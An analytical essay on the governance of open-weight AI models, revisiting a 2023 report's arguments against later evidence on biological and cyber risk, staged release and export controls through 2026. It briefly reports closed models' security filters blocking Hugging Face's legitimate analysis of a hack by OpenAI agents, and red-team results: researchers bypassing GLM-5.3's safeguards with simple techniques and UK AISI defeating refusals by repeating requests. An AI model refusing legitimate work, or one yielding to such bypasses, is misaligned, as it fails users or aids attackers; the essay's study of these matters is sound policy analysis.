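On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available, but wanted to offer similar models once strong enough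 safeguards were in place. It also suggested that an independent body might one day take over such projects.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is good evidence that defenders can benefit from a powerful model without holding its weights. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements, but thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. It also expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Restricted access had given a small group of defenders a head start, but most others did not yet have access.

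In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards that general release would require and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and said its safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had judged existing safeguards insufficient less than three months earlier.

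Fable 5 uses separate AI systems to detect risky requests. Requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and apparent attempts at distillation, go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the system also caught harmless requests, but that it intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, only to existing Mythos Preview users, and planned to let others apply later. In October it introduced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

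This resembles the report's staged release and structured access, except that Anthropic staged the release by audience and kept the weights private throughout. Anthropic also chose the partners and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Blocking distillation protects its business as well as the public, so its motives are mixed, as Shevlane saw with the restrictions on GPT-3.

### What governments have required

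The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act exempts open models from much of the required documentation if their weights are public and their licence allows people to use, change and share them freely. Unlike the report, the Act makes the licence a condition, so models released under terms like Llama 2's may not qualify. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this category. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. This is close to the report's fifth recommendation, although the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

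The United States chose a voluntary approach. Its commerce department had recommended in 2024 that the government monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order on the most advanced models, less than two weeks after postponing a similar one for fear of weakening America's lead, PBS reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that federal agencies must develop classified tests of cyber abilities and set a threshold for the models the order covers. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners, and may choose those partners jointly with the government. That would reduce a developer's control over who gets early access,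 but it falls short of the broader body Seger and colleagues wanted. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

Ten days later, the commerce department required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.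 Anthropic later restored both models.

The episode shows how much control a developer keeps over a hosted model, and how abruptly a government can use that control. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the company nor the government could have withdrawn the copies. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points. A licence requirement might stop an American developer before it publishes a model. It would do little about copies that people abroad had already downloaded, or about weights that a foreign developer released.

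## Critics, replies and later evidence, October 2023 to December 2026

### A check of the biological citations

Within weeks, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn had checked the report's evidence on biological weapons in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). 1a3orn first set two conditions that such evidence should meet before anyone uses it to restrict open models. Under the principle of substitution, it must show that a language model gives people information they could not easily find in textbooks or on the web. Under the blocker principle, it must also show that missing information is what stops people from making these weapons. 1a3orn compared this with atomic bombs, where the hard part is getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.

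1a3orn then checked every citation on biological risk in the report and thought none of them gave good evidence for the report's conclusion. One described a tester who used GPT-4 to find a new molecule and order it. The tester had connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, checking suppliers and planning a synthesis, and the molecule resembled a cancer drug. 1a3orn argued that someone who can set all that up probably doesn't need GPT-4.

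1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best evidence in the set, but the company had published its conclusions without its data. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models, but outsiders could not tell whether they had also looked for the same information on the web.

The report also cited an experiment in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named suitable viruses and described ways to obtain them. The experiment had no control group using only a search engine, so it cannot show whether the chatbots made a difference. Another cited paper reported no experiment and called the risks "still largely speculative".

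1a3orn concluded that the report "vastly misrepresents the state of the evidence", and suspected that its funding was part of the reason. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had funded GovAI and several of the groups the report cited. Commenters replied that the foundation's grantees choose their own research, and that it had also funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn relied on. The missing control group is a flaw in the study regardless of who funded it.

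### What the replies conceded

1a3orn had described the report as a case for banning powerful open models. Commenters objected that it proposed no ban on existing ones, and pointed to the disclaimer in footnote 30. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but argued that the footnote, taken literally, makes the report's claim almost a tautology, because nobody favours releasing a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. 1a3orn added that the detailed recommendations make sense only if the danger is fairly close.

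One of the report's coauthors accepted the criticism of the quality of the biological literature and of how strongly the report had stated its case. The coauthor also corrected 1a3orn's claim that many policy experts had praised the report. The four people 1a3orn had linked to were all coauthors, and had mostly said they were pleased to have contributed.

A second experiment, by SecureBio, appeared too late for Seger and colleagues to cite. Participants with some biology training questioned Llama 2, and a version of it without safeguards, about obtaining a pandemic virus. One of the study's authors made larger concessions, agreeing that a control group using web search would have made the work substantially more rigorous and that the study did not show that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts.

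The same author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that a good model works as a cheap tutor and can answer the practical questions a student would otherwise take to a senior colleague. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models will have almost no effect on biology research over the next three to ten years. The author also argued that anyone who expects the models to help cure cancer should also expect them to give some help with weapons.

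1a3orn answered that speeding up all laboratory work by 40%, including that of terrorists, would probably be good for the world. This argument is persuasive for attacks on the scale of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, but much less so for an engineered pandemic, where one success could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of faster research. In 2023 neither side had data on how much a model helps with the step that stops an attacker. A SecureBio employee said that biosecurity researchers hold some evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws passed based on secret evidence should be all the more careful with the reasoning they do publish.

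### A six-step test of marginal risk

1a3orn had looked only at biology, but in February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which turned the idea of substitution into a general method for assessing marginal risk. Its 25 authors included Stella Biderman and Peter Cihon, who had commented on the GovAI report before publication.

Their framework has six steps. They applied it to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and used Seger and colleagues as the example for cybersecurity:

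| Step | What an analysis should establish | Mark for Seger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, and how | Partial: malware in very broad terms, no clear attackers |
| Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Absent |
| Existing defences | How society already protects itself | Partial: examples such as bug bounties, little on how well they work |
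| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | Absent: no known incidents, no comparison with web search or closed models |
| Ease of defence | Whether new defences could deal with the added risk | Partial: bug bounties and staged release, but not AI tools for defenders |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Absent: a tentative view of the overall balance, not worked out for cybersecurity |

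Six of the seven studies were incomplete, all but one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but is insufficient by itself to show that open models add risk. That is a fair way to treat a policy report that covered many kinds of misuse briefly, but the incompleteness still matters because much of the report's argument relies on cyberattacks.

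Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method themselves. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could also use AI. This judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not change the balance dramatically. They found that open models added considerable risk in the creation of fake sexual images of real people, because open image models can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person and can run on a phone.

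The framework does not weigh risks against benefits, as its authors acknowledged. It also does not settle what a developer should do while the evidence is missing, which is the real disagreement between the two sides. Seger and colleagues were writing about models that did not exist yet, so nobody could measure their marginal risk. Once a model is trained, its developer can measure that risk before release, roughly as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

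### The wider case for openness

Other critics opposed the report's position without addressing the report. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023. Its signatories accepted that open models can be abused but said that proprietary ones can be too, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

In December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and others argued in Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that licensing and liability for later harm would burden open developers most, because they cannot control what users do with a modified model. They also argued that licences for expensive models would miss the best-documented harms, such as fake sexual images, because the image generators used to make them cost far less to train. They preferred to intervene at choke points further along,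 which for biological weapons might be the companies that make DNA to order. These arguments bear directly on the GovAI report's fifth recommendation, which considered both liability and regulation.

In July 2024 the US commerce department published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a study the White House had ordered. The department assessed the marginal risks and benefits of releasing model weights, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. Both camps could accept this, since Seger and colleagues had not asked for restrictions on existing models.

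### Biology: a forecast comes due

In July 2023, Anthropic forecast a serious risk of biological misuse between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and the report quoted that forecast. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, made a stronger claim to Congress that summer, saying there was a substantial risk that by then, without safeguards, AI systems could fill in all the missing pieces for a large-scale biological attack.

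*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of controlled experiment that critics had wanted, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Because the novices had to do the work and not just describe it, the trial comes closer to testing the blocker principle than any study in the report. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists or newer models.

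In September 2026 Anthropic treated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to the model's system card. The lower threshold concerns known weapons and the higher one novel weapons. A little over three years after making the forecast, Anthropic was therefore applying its own stricter protections to a model it considered capable enough to need them. This supports the forecast only in part, because it is again a developer's judgement about its own model and does not show that a novice could complete the laboratory work. Amodei's version of the forecast, in which AI fills in all the missing pieces, has not been publicly confirmed.

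### Cyberattacks and the gap between open and closed models

The evidence on cyberattacks has shifted further in the report's favour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

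The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, a model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on them as closed models from February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. The attack on one network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as a closed model released the previous November. UK AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had few such networks and they lacked active defenders. A long run cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

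*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also put the model's cyber abilities level with those of a closed model from February. Other open models did worse. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, against an average of 76.2% for top US models.

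A gap measured in months is also harder to interpret when the leading models start improving faster. By December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two closed models that had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. A six-month gap could therefore mean a much larger difference in capability than it did in 2025. The estimate still gives a rough length, a short one, for the head start that restricted access can provide.

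Software patches may also give defenders less of an advantage than the report predicted. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could use a browser's published security fixes to build working attacks before users received the update.

Actual attacks have increased too. In October 2026, disclosures of critical software flaws came so fast that people began to speak of "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026) re-examined his earlier views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, though he read the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap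 open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

The centre also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This partly supports both sides. Open models appear to be adding to the number of attacks, the marginal risk that nobody could demonstrate in 2024. Existing defences still work where people use them, as Kapoor and colleagues expected. The warning doesn't separate the contribution of open models from that of resold closed ones, and it describes nothing close to the extreme risks in the report's definition.

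### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not publish the weights until 28 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted time to test and strengthen the safeguards, and that it gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that, according to Z.ai, these abilities had developed faster than expected. Z.ai's own figures showed GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 at finding flaws, but behind it by a wider margin at exploiting them.

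This was a brief staged release that ended with the weights in public. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that open-source software developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control those tools. Project Glasswing had indeed left most such teams out.

Anthropic replied a month later with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

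Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so its findings need outside support. Some comes from UK AISI, which had met few refusals from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and overcame DeepSeek's by repeating the request. The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview is less certain. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

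Closed models' safeguards can hinder defenders. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), reported that Hugging Face had to use an open model to analyse a hack by OpenAI agents in July because its questions about the incident had triggered closed models' security filters. According to the same article, many experts favour staged release.

Elizabeth Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, told the magazine that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Her comment is consistent with the 2023 report, which took concerns about concentration of power seriously.

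Advocates of openness now also argue from national interest. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, pointed out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and urged the United States to build safer ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that US rules against open models would give other countries the lead in developing them. In 2023, the open model that most worried US senators came from Meta, an American company subject to US law. If the US government followed the report's fifth recommendation today, it could restrain American developers but not Chinese ones such as Z.ai.

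In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the framework, expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Seger and colleagues had also wanted better defences, as a condition for publishing a model they would at first withhold. Because open models are only months behind the leading closed ones, defenders may have to be ready even if one developer withholds its model.
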